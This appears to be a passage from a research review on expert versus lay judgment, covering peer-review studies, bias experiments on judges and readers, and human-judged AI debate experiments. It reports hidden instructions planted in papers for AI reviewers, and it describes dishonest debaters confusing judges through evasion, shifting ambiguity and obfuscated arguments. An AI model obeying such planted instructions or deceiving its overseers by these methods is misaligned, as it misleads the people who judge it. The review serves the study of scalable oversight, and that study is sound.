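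The committees differed much more than this. At a committee in the middle of the range, an application one standard deviation better than another was 6.3% more likely to get funded. The figure was 13.3% at a committee three quarters of the way up. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to succeed. Those committees may have had other priorities, such as supporting new investigators, but a funder could probably still gain more by finding out why committees differ than by excluding reviewers who know the applicant's work.

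Citations are a weak measure of truth, however, because they come from the same community as the reviewers. If a whole subfield believes something false, reviewers who share the belief will seem well informed. Li's result shows that close reviewers are better at predicting what their colleagues will find useful, which often, but not always, requires real knowledge.

Li found that close reviewers were more generous, while Boudreau found that they were harsher. The studies measured closeness differently. Li used whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, which usually means the reviewer found the applicant's work useful. Boudreau used the subject terms a reviewer shared with the proposal, which imply no approval. NIH reviewers also know the applicants' names and discuss their applications in committee, while Boudreau's evaluators worked alone and saw no names. Hiding names may therefore reduce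 reviewers' attachment to applicants without reducing their knowledge of the subject, though neither study tested this directly.

Some ties can make a judge favor a candidate without giving the judge any relevant knowledge. In *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues found that sharing a hometown with a member of the selection committee raised a candidate's chance of election to China's national academies of science and engineering by 39%. The whole advantage came from the stage that involved an in-person meeting. Candidates who won with such a tie were half as likely to have a high-impact publication as those who won without one. The funder's dilemma doesn't arise in this case, because excluding the connected judge loses no relevant knowledge.

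Reviewers can be attached to theories as well as people. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their theoretical views, and they found fault with methods that other reviewers had accepted. Specialists' ability to spot flaws is less useful if they use it mainly on conclusions they dislike.

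### How often reviewers agree

Choosing reviewers well has a limited effect if chance decides a large share of the verdicts. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how consistent its verdicts were by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If the committees had picked papers at random at the same acceptance rates, they would have disagreed on about 39%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

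The conference had grown enormously by 2021, when it repeated the experiment with 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the organizers had rerun the process. The decisions were fairly arbitrary to begin with, and growth doesn't seem to have made them much more arbitrary.

Boudreau's evaluators also disagreed widely. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in individual scores. Even after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was, two evaluators would typically differ by nearly two points on the same proposal. That is about twice the effect of moving from the evaluator closest to the subject to the most distant one.

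Averaging helps with this kind of disagreement. If a share r of the variation in single scores comes from the proposals, and the rest is independent from one reviewer to the next, then in the average of k scores that share rises to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.25, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of a panel's average score at 0.5 with three reviewers and about 0.82 with fourteen. But reliability measures how reproducible the scores are, not how accurate, so adding reviewers won't correct a shared dislike of novel work.

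Reviewers also seem better at rejecting bad work than at ranking good work. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later tracked citations to the submitted papers (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Rejected papers with higher scores earned more citations when they appeared elsewhere, but scores and citations were unrelated among accepted papers.

The trade magazine Lab Manager reports a similar finding for NIH grants. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues found that scores could separate the top 20% of projects from those in the bottom half, but did little to predict which of the top 20% would be cited most. However, *How Effective is Peer Review?*, which Li presented to the NIH in 2015, reports that better scores did predict more citations, even among applicants with similar records. Both findings can be true, because scores can be useful on average over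 thousands of grants but nearly useless for choosing between two strong ones.

An AI developer who relies on human reviewers would face the same problem. If two capable models each give a polished answer to a hard question, the reviewer has to choose between answers near the top of the quality range, where human judgments have been least reliable. Training would reward the winner even when it won by luck, though luck does less harm than a taste that reviewers share, which a model can learn to exploit.

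### Whether insiders reward jargon

Jargon is an obvious candidate for such a taste, because it is easy to imitate, signals membership and takes insiders no effort to read. Yet the best-known figures on jargon in science suggest that it hurts. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (2021), Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola examined 21,486 papers about caves, which biologists, geologists and archaeologists all study. Papers with more specialist terms in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations.

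The title claims more than the data can prove, since Martínez and Mammola could not assign jargon at random. A paper on the anatomy of one cave beetle needs more specialist terms than a paper on how caves form, and it would have fewer potential readers even in plain language.

The finding is also weak evidence about how reviewers respond to jargon. Citations can come from anyone who finds a paper useful, including people in neighboring fields whom jargon might put off. But two or three specialists review the paper first, and they may understand the terms easily and may trust an author who uses them correctly. Jargon could therefore help a paper through review and then limit its readership, much as debaters who speak fast can win at national tournaments but lose in front of parents.

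Some evidence links specialist wording to success among insiders. In *What Words Are Worth* (2019), David Markowitz analyzed the abstracts of 19,569 grants from the US National Science Foundation. Awards tended to be larger when abstracts were longer, used fewer common words and had a more certain tone. Each extra word was associated with about $372 more in funding. But every proposal in the sample had won funding, so the data can't show whether the wording helped anyone win. Expensive projects may also need longer descriptions and rarer words.

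Neither study measures b, the judges' sensitivity to persuasive features in the logistic model, because each compares different texts by different people. A proper test would give reviewers plain and technical versions of the same papers, some with planted errors. Laboratory studies of impressive-sounding nonsense have used much shorter texts.

Correct use of jargon can also be evidence of competence. Someone who misuses a standard term has probably not read much of the literature, so a reviewer has good reason to take the mistake into account. This works as long as learning to use the terms takes about as much effort as learning the subject. Language models now let people use the terms correctly with almost no effort, so reviewers who rely on correct usage learn much less from it than they did ten years ago.

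### How well lay people predict replication

If recognizing good work requires specialist knowledge, lay people should be bad at telling which findings will hold up. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested this in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020). They gave 233 people without a professional background in the social sciences short, plain descriptions of 27 well-known studies and asked whether each finding would replicate. Other researchers had already tried to repeat all 27.

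The lay participants were right 59% of the time from the descriptions alone. When the researchers also told participants how strong the original statistical evidence was, accuracy rose to 67%. Lay people may have done this well because many social-science findings concern everyday behavior, so even someone who has never read a journal can be suspicious of a surprising claim about how a hot drink changes people's opinions of strangers. They would probably have no such intuitions about a cell-signaling pathway.

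Experts seem to do somewhat better than lay people. *Predicting replicability* (2021), by Michael Gordon and colleagues, combined several projects in which researchers bet on whether studies would replicate. Across 103 findings, the market price pointed to the right outcome 73% of the time. This isn't a fair comparison, because a market pools the knowledge of many traders, while the lay figures of 59% and 67% describe individual guesses. The two sets of studies also overlapped only partly. Some of the experts' apparent advantage may therefore come from pooling many people's judgments.

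A replication tests a reviewer's verdict better than a citation count does, because it depends much less on colleagues' tastes. It can still fail when the original finding is true, by bad luck or because the new team changed something important.

For oversight games, it matters more that nobody was trying to fool the participants. Hoogeveen and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and left out the jargon. An author who wanted lay readers to believe a weak finding would have written a different description, so the 59% is a poor guide to how lay readers would do against practiced arguers. The rise to 67% also suggests that one useful, reliable number can help a lay judge about as much as a good deal of training, as long as the number doesn't have to come from one of the contestants.

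### When authors may not understand their own papers

Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, in *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), estimated that reviewers had used AI to write at least 15.8% of the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference. These reviews tended to give higher scores. Among papers near the borderline, those with at least one AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. This does not show that the AI-assisted reviewers were wrong, but a paper's chances depended partly on whether its reviewers used AI, which had nothing to do with the work itself.

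Some authors have already tried to exploit AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 papers containing hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, for any AI reader to give a positive review. This was the first such trick to come to light, and it is crude enough that editors can search for it. Persuasive features that work on a popular model without looking like instructions would be much harder to find. If most reviewers use the same few models, one such feature could influence nearly all their reviews.

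AI-written papers create a different problem, because many of them may be correct. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting and gave its reasons in *Explaining the New Policies*. AI tools have made it much easier for authors to write papers that make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problem or the field. These authors may be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

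The committee also feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665. The committee had relied on authors to hold back weaker papers because they knew the conference's standards, and it doesn't expect newcomers to do the same.

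Under the new rules, each author may appear on at most five submissions. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to give their names, post their papers publicly, disclose any substantial use of AI and submit a video explaining the work. Reviewers may use language models to help them if the authors consent, but they remain responsible for their reviews. Posting the papers publicly makes this easier, since giving a public paper to a chatbot doesn't breach confidentiality.

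STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a talk of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to present them. The talk should explain why the problem matters, what the main ideas are and how the proof overcomes its difficulties. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and it can't fill gaps in the paper. But they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

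This rule makes sense for a conference that wants speakers who can discuss their work, but it changes what a verdict means. An author can give an excellent talk about a proof with a subtle mistake, or be unable to explain a correct proof that an AI system found. If STOC rejected the second paper because of the talk, that rejection would not be evidence about whether the theorem is true. Training a mathematical AI system on STOC's decisions would reward a mixture of correctness, importance and the coauthor's skill as a speaker.

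Talks also reveal information that blind review hides. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality, but they will still see the authors' faces, hear their accents and know their names. Li's NIH reviewers favored applicants whose work they knew, and in the Chinese academies, hometown ties helped only once people met in person. These effects may be weaker at STOC, because reviewers watch a video instead of meeting the authors, and mathematicians can check a proof more rigorously than an academy can check a career. Still, if reviewers are short of time and have twice as many papers to read, they will be tempted to start with the paper that a familiar colleague presents smoothly.

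The video may be harder to fake than a paper, because an author who understands nothing can submit a fluent text but would have to memorize a half-hour explanation and deliver it convincingly. However, reviewers can't ask questions during a video, so a well-rehearsed speaker can stick to a script that an AI system may have written. A short live interview would be a stronger test, for the same reason that a judge who could interrupt did better in Irving and Askell's informal debates, but with 1,665 papers it would take far more of the reviewers' time.

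Under ICLR's blunter approach for 2027, each author can submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The limit probably keeps out a lot of careless work. But it also gives established members twenty times as many chances as outsiders, regardless of the quality of their papers, which makes the conference a little more insular.

AI can also help before a paper reaches any reviewer. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff describes a voluntary trial that offered AI feedback to authors submitting to the conference. The feedback could help authors remove real errors, or it could lead them to fix only what an AI reviewer would flag. Organizers could test this by giving the feedback to a random half of the volunteers and having specialists check both groups' papers for mistakes.

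STOC calls its 2027 rules experiments, but every submission has to follow them, so there is no comparison group. The committee could create one by showing the videos to a random half of each paper's reviewers. If those reviewers caught more of the errors that later came to light than the other half did, the videos would be helping them judge the mathematics. If they only became more favorable to good speakers, presentation would be influencing the conference's expert reviewers.

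## Experiments that give experts and lay people the same misleading material

Ordinary peer review can't show whether a reviewer who praises a technical paper liked the research or the technical language. Experimenters can find out by writing the material themselves. They take a short text, add something that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant sentence about the brain, and randomly assign people to read the text with or without it. If the average ratings of the two versions differ by more than chance would explain, the addition caused the difference. Repeating the experiment with people of different training shows whom the addition influences most.

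Researchers can randomly assign which version people read, but not who becomes a judge or a neuroscientist. If professionals resist the added sentence, their training may be the reason, or the profession may attract people who would have resisted it anyway. Many experimenters have also recruited only professionals or only lay people, so readers have to compare the two groups across different experiments. Many of these experiments measure only the presentation effect. To measure the truth advantage as well, researchers must vary whether the text is good.

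### Political sympathies in legal cases

In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave the same two legal cases to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one case, a group had left 400 large, refillable water containers in a wildlife preserve on the Mexican border, where the law banned depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the group wanted to help migrants crossing the desert illegally. The other half read that the group was building a fence to keep migrants out and meant to drink the water itself.

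In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning center without knowing that this was illegal. Participants had to decide whether not knowing was a defense. The center offered abortions in one version and counseled women on alternatives to abortion in the other.

These details shouldn't affect how a court reads the statutes, but they strongly affected the public's judgments. Among people who valued established authority and individual responsibility, 77% found that the migrants' helpers had broken the law, while 41% said the same of the fence builders. Among people who valued equality and collective responsibility, 52% found that the helpers had broken the law and 74% that the fence builders had.

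The table combines the results for both cases. The shift is how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values than when it went against them.

| Group | Shift toward the congenial verdict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

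The judges were clearly less biased than the public. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the judges' result was twenty times more consistent with no bias than with a bias of 10 points, but only about three times more consistent with no bias than with a bias of 5. The gap between judges and lawyers could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that experience as a judge reduces bias beyond what legal training does. The students' result is too imprecise to show whether they differed from the public or from the professionals.

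The same participants also rated the danger of things like global warming and legal marijuana, and on these questions the judges and lawyers divided according to their values, much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training protects people from political bias only when they do professional work. They use the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's phrase "situation sense" for a trained habit of noticing the features of a case that matter, and compare it to the way strong chess players see at once that a position is promising.

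The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker than for the first, because the risk questions were a survey, while the legal cases were an experiment with one detail changed at random. Two judges may disagree about marijuana because they process evidence in a biased way, or because they have read different things or mean different things by "risk". A fairer test would give judges a problem outside the law, such as assessing the methods of a medical trial, and randomly vary which side the trial's result supports.

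The second case was also rather easy for lawyers. Between 82% and 95% of them found a violation, whatever their values and whichever center they read about, so there was little room for bias to affect the result. Lawyers disagreed more about the water containers, where the judges' estimated shift was −6 points, plus or minus 20. That is still well below the public's shift of 29 points. But this experiment gives a developer no good reason to expect a lawyer to judge a debate on climate policy neutrally.

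An older experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci (1999) had similar results. They asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters murder. Judges for and against the death penalty gave similar rulings on whether a court should admit the research as evidence, while the students' rulings depended on their views of the death penalty. The judges' views did affect their answers to the broader question of whether the death penalty is constitutional, but as Kahan and colleagues point out, that question includes moral considerations that a judge may legitimately weigh.

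### Errors that judicial training leaves in place

Other experiments have found sitting judges much easier to influence. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) asked 167 federal magistrate judges how much they would award a plaintiff badly injured by a truck. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was obviously groundless, but the judges who ruled on it awarded about $880,000 on average, compared with about $1.25 million from the others. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull toward an irrelevant number.

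Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested judges for five errors, including anchoring, but did not test lay people. The judges seemed somewhat less prone to two of the errors than lay people and other professionals in earlier research, but not to anchoring.

In 2007 the same researchers published the scores of about 250 state judges on a three-question test of whether people stop to check their intuitions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The judges got an average of 1.23 questions right, less than half. Kahan and colleagues put the average for the public at about 0.65, which would place a typical judge in the top quarter.

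High scores on this test don't explain why judges resisted political bias in the Kahan experiment. In earlier research that Kahan and colleagues cite, people who reasoned more carefully were more politically divided on issues like climate change, perhaps because they were better at finding reasons to support their side's beliefs. If judges had differed from the public only in reasoning more carefully, they might have shown more bias.

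Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) then tested whether judges could ignore information that the rules of evidence exclude, a skill they use routinely. The judges struggled to disregard a settlement demand, a confidential conversation between a lawyer and client, and the sexual history of a woman who said a man had raped her, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. But they did ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had had good enough grounds for it.

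Asking judges to ignore inadmissible evidence tests whether they follow a rule more than whether they are accurate. If a plaintiff privately admits to a lawyer that the accident was their own fault, a judge who lets this influence the verdict breaks the rule but probably gets closer to the truth. Being influenced by an irrelevant number like the $75,000 doesn't bring a judge closer to the truth.

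The 2005 experiments also had no lay group, but Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos (1994) gave judges and jurors the same product liability case. Inadmissible information influenced both groups about equally. If this holds generally, the usual practice of keeping such evidence from jurors while letting the judge see it protects trials less than lawyers assume.

People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie also found that judges ruled more favorably for sympathetic people. In one of their cases, a man used marijuana for medical reasons under a law that required a serious or debilitating condition. The sympathetic version had bone cancer and severe pain, while the unsympathetic one had occasional mild seizures. Kahan and colleagues object that this difference matters under the law, so even a judge with no feelings could have treated the two men differently.

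### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known experiments on irrelevant technical language. Participants read about psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation of this finding was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while a bad one only repeated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The researchers added a remark to some explanations of each kind, saying that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

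The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts, with each group in a separate study. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, and the students still showed this effect after a semester of the course. Experts did not find bad explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience added, and they rated good explanations lower when it was included.

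Finding an effect in one small group but not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues therefore put 430 people at six levels of expertise into a single online experiment (*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, 2024). Each person rated up to four explanations from −3 to 3. The last column below, derived from their statistical model, gives the factor by which added neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating, so 1 means no effect.

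| Highest qualification | People | Effect of added neuroscience on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

The model assumes that each step in expertise has the same effect, so the values for single rows are approximate. The researchers also recruited fewer than the 1,000 participants they had hoped for, and fewer than 90 were specialists. But the overall pattern was strong and agrees with the original finding that experts may even rate an explanation lower when it includes irrelevant neuroscience.

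Expertise reduced the presentation effect in this experiment, but it did not clearly help people tell good explanations from bad ones. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that this gap grew with expertise. Some people with years of academic experience gave 2 or 3 points to an explanation that explained nothing. Experts did better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, expert participants in that study rated good explanations at 1.53 and bad ones at −0.66.

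Väth and colleagues also report a demonstration that one of them ran with 887 biology and biochemistry students in a university lecture from 2008 to 2022. Each student rated one of four explanations of the same finding on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience barely raised the ratings of the bad explanation but greatly lowered those of the good one, so the gap between them shrank from 0.87 points to 0.21. These students resemble the invented judges S, who find jargon confusing but aren't drawn to the side that uses it. However, the demonstration used only one finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year. The pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

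### How well the neuroscience effect replicates

Several teams have reproduced the effect of irrelevant neuroscience on lay people. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues found it among 385 college students in four experiments without an expert group (*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, 2015). Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild but reliable effect on lay people. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfied they were with an explanation than when they gave jury verdicts.

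A famous 2008 experiment seemed to show that a brain image made a scientific claim more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated it ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect in the combined data.

The general version of the text effect is now in doubt too. It holds that people like any explanation better when it mentions a more basic science, as when a biological explanation contains irrelevant chemistry. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find this effect in three preregistered online experiments, even though some of their materials were identical to the original ones. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought, or may be changing over time. If readers have become used to such language,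 arguers would need a newer way to impress them.

*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) investigated why irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying. People found longer explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience had an effect beyond that of length. A plain mention of the brain worked as well as technical vocabulary. In another experiment, 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation directly, as the judge of a debate would. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. An honest debater might therefore be tempted to add irrelevant neuroscience to keep up with an opponent who uses it.

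Silas and colleagues (2021) varied the quality and language of explanations of how COVID-19 vaccines work. Unnecessary technical terms made bad explanations seem better but good ones seem worse. People who thought better of an explanation were also more willing to get vaccinated, so the wording could affect their health. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have reacted differently.

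### Meaningless equations and legal jargon

Mathematics can impress people in the same way. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about the job prospects of former prisoners. One of the two, chosen at random for each participant, ended with an extra sentence that included an equation and described a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract. Each abstract carried the equation for half of the participants, so real differences in quality between the abstracts should cancel out.

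| Field of degree | People | Points gained from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The differences between fields were statistically significant, although the medical group was too small to say much about. Having read more research did not help, as the equation impressed people who had read more than 100 reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Experience in mathematics, rather than in academic life generally, seems to have helped, though Eriksson didn't test anyone's mathematical skill.

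The mathematically trained group's result is less impressive than it looks. Someone who understood that the equation was nonsense might have marked the abstract down heavily, but the group's average penalty was just over one point. Perhaps these participants skipped the sentence, or noticed it and assumed that the full paper would explain it. The task paid fifty cents for about five minutes, and nobody checked the participants' degrees. The experiment also had no group without a postgraduate degree, so it compares specialists with people trained in other fields rather than with lay people.

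Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson (2023) showed American lawyers contract passages in traditional legal language and in plain English. The lawyers, like laypeople in earlier research, understood and remembered the traditional versions less well. They also considered the plain contracts just as enforceable, and better overall. Gibson told MIT News that the lawyers overwhelmingly preferred plain English however the researchers asked.

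People who tell a researcher that they prefer simple writing may still trust a contract more when it looks like a typical contract. *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a critique on the contract-writing blog Adams Drafting, calls the article misleading because of flaws in the study's design.

If lawyers dislike legalese, it must persist for some other reason. In *Even laypeople use legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson asked ordinary people to write laws, and found that they too wrote in a more convoluted way when the text was supposed to be an official law. The researchers compare this to a magic spell, which has to sound unusual to seem powerful. So we can't infer from insiders' use of jargon that jargon makes them more likely to believe a claim.

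### Does training protect only what it practises?

If Kahan and colleagues' explanation is right, training should protect people on the tasks their profession practises and do little for them elsewhere. The other experiments provide a rough test of this.

| People and task | Part of their usual work? | Did training protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and lawyers interpreting a statute | Yes | Yes |
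| Judges and lawyers rating social risks | No | Apparently not |
| Judges setting damages after seeing an irrelevant figure | Yes | No |
| Judges ignoring inadmissible information | Yes | For some kinds only |
| Neuroscientists reading irrelevant neuroscience | Yes | Yes |
| Science and mathematics graduates reading a meaningless equation | Yes, for many | Yes |
| Experienced readers of research without mathematical training reading the same equation | No | No |

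The explanation fits the results on technical language, where people resisted misuse of the subject they knew. It also fits Eriksson's finding that general academic experience did not help participants. It fails most clearly for judges doing work they do every week. On this account, someone who has decided hundreds of injury cases should be hard to distract with a figure of $75,000.

Practice may help only when it teaches people what to look for. A neuroscientist knows what frontal lobe activity could and couldn't explain. Courts have decided many cases on when the police may search, which gives judges something to consider besides the result of the search. But no formula converts a serious injury into dollars, and a judge who awards too little may never find out, so years of setting damages might not correct the error.

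This revision still leaves some of the results unexplained. The judges could disregard the unlawful confession but not the confidential conversation with a lawyer, even though the rules on such conversations are detailed and familiar. They may have felt more strongly about the confession because police misconduct was involved. Explanations like this are easy to think of afterwards, and to show that one is right, researchers would have to use it to predict the result of a new experiment.

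If something like the revised explanation is true, a debate judge's experience would protect against some tricks but not others. Years of taking notes on each argument in a round might make a judge hard to charm, but would do little to help the judge notice that a claim about steel and collapsing bridges is absurd.

### Nobody to point out the trick

Nobody told Eriksson's participants that the equation had nothing to do with foraging. In a debate, the opponent could have told them. This would probably help lay judges more than experts, who may have noticed the problem already, so experiments with short texts may exaggerate the gap between the two groups. But a judge who can't read the equation would still have to decide whom to believe if one debater called it essential and the other called it nonsense.

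These experiments also lack an arguer who adapts to the judges. The neuroscientists resisted irrelevant neuroscience, but nobody spent months looking for something that would mislead them. Experimenters have since added jargon to one side of full AI debates, which is closer to the real situation.

Short texts also leave out most of the information a judge normally has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe the same difficulty in research that compares judges with software for predicting reoffending. Experiments make the comparison fair by giving everyone the same facts, but real judges also see things like remorse or a gang tattoo, which may inform or mislead them.

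The experiments on inadmissible evidence come closest to including an opponent, because the judges knew exactly which information to ignore and in some cases had excluded it themselves. The information often influenced them anyway. It was usually relevant, so it may have been harder to dismiss than a meaningless equation. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that exposing a trick always removes its effect, even when the judge agrees it was a trick.

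## AI debates judged by people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI became the first to test debate as an oversight game with human judges. The team followed Irving and Askell's suggestion and mostly did without AI, using people as both the honest and the dishonest debater. Language models have since replaced the human debaters, and the rules have changed. But the team kept careful notes on how dishonest debaters avoided being caught, and some of the debaters' methods would work just as well for a machine.

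### How human debaters confused their judges, 2019–2020

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require an understanding of physics but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

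Barnes and colleagues first recruited judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but these workers tried to finish as fast as possible. The team then switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on one. After that, the team mostly gave up statistical comparisons and tried out new rules among themselves. Their account is therefore good evidence of how judges get confused, but not of how often this happens.

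Dishonest debaters sometimes did well by evading questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and many debates turned into two people repeating their best points. Dishonest debaters also did well by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this framework seemed to do worse than one who presented their own case.

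Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but no water needs to spill, because the air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater can switch to whichever meaning the opponent isn't attacking. It is hard to explain this to a judge in 250 characters, and honest debaters are sometimes ambiguous too, so the judge can't simply punish ambiguity.

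A tournament judge who takes notes on each argument and its reply might have caught the evasions, because an unanswered question would leave a gap in the notes. The notes wouldn't show that "displacement" had changed its meaning, but a physicist would probably notice. This is only a guess, since the team didn't compare these kinds of judge.

Barnes and colleagues responded to ambiguity with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which meaning will help its side later. People can't be copied, so the team designed substitutes, such as returning to an earlier round and replaying the debate once the opponent had committed to an answer.

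They then ran into arguments too large for either debater to check. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw somewhere, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. The honest debater can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A more expert judge might not help much, because the debaters are already experts and can't find the mistake either.

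### Judges who could not read the story

Later experimenters controlled more carefully what the judges knew. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that only the arguers could read in full. The arguers could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. On average, judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story.

The 19 judges were insiders who also took turns as debaters, and most had debated competitively. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. When judging, they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate, and they learned the right answer after each session. A leaderboard ranked them by how much confidence they had placed in the right answers, with a small penalty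 for each extra round.

| Arguers | Judges correct, debate | Judges correct, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant for human arguers but not for GPT-4. One reason is that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. Consultancy therefore looked safe with GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was a weak arguer, so this result doesn't justify relying on consultancy with a stronger one. The comparison is also somewhat imperfect because the researchers added consultancy and the AI arguers partway through, and the participants changed over the months.

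Michael and colleagues examined about two dozen wrong verdicts in human debates, allowing each to have several causes. In 46%, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose the other's lies. They blamed rhetoric and style for only 8%, or about two verdicts. That low figure is encouraging, but like Kalven and Zeisel's low figure for lawyers' skill, it relies on people recognizing what swayed a verdict.

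Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, but only AI arguers and a different kind of judge. They recruited 30 people through a referral-based annotation platform and kept 21 after a trial period. These judges practiced on seven batches of questions over five weeks, then judged 47 more over four weeks. They got no feedback after their initial training. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

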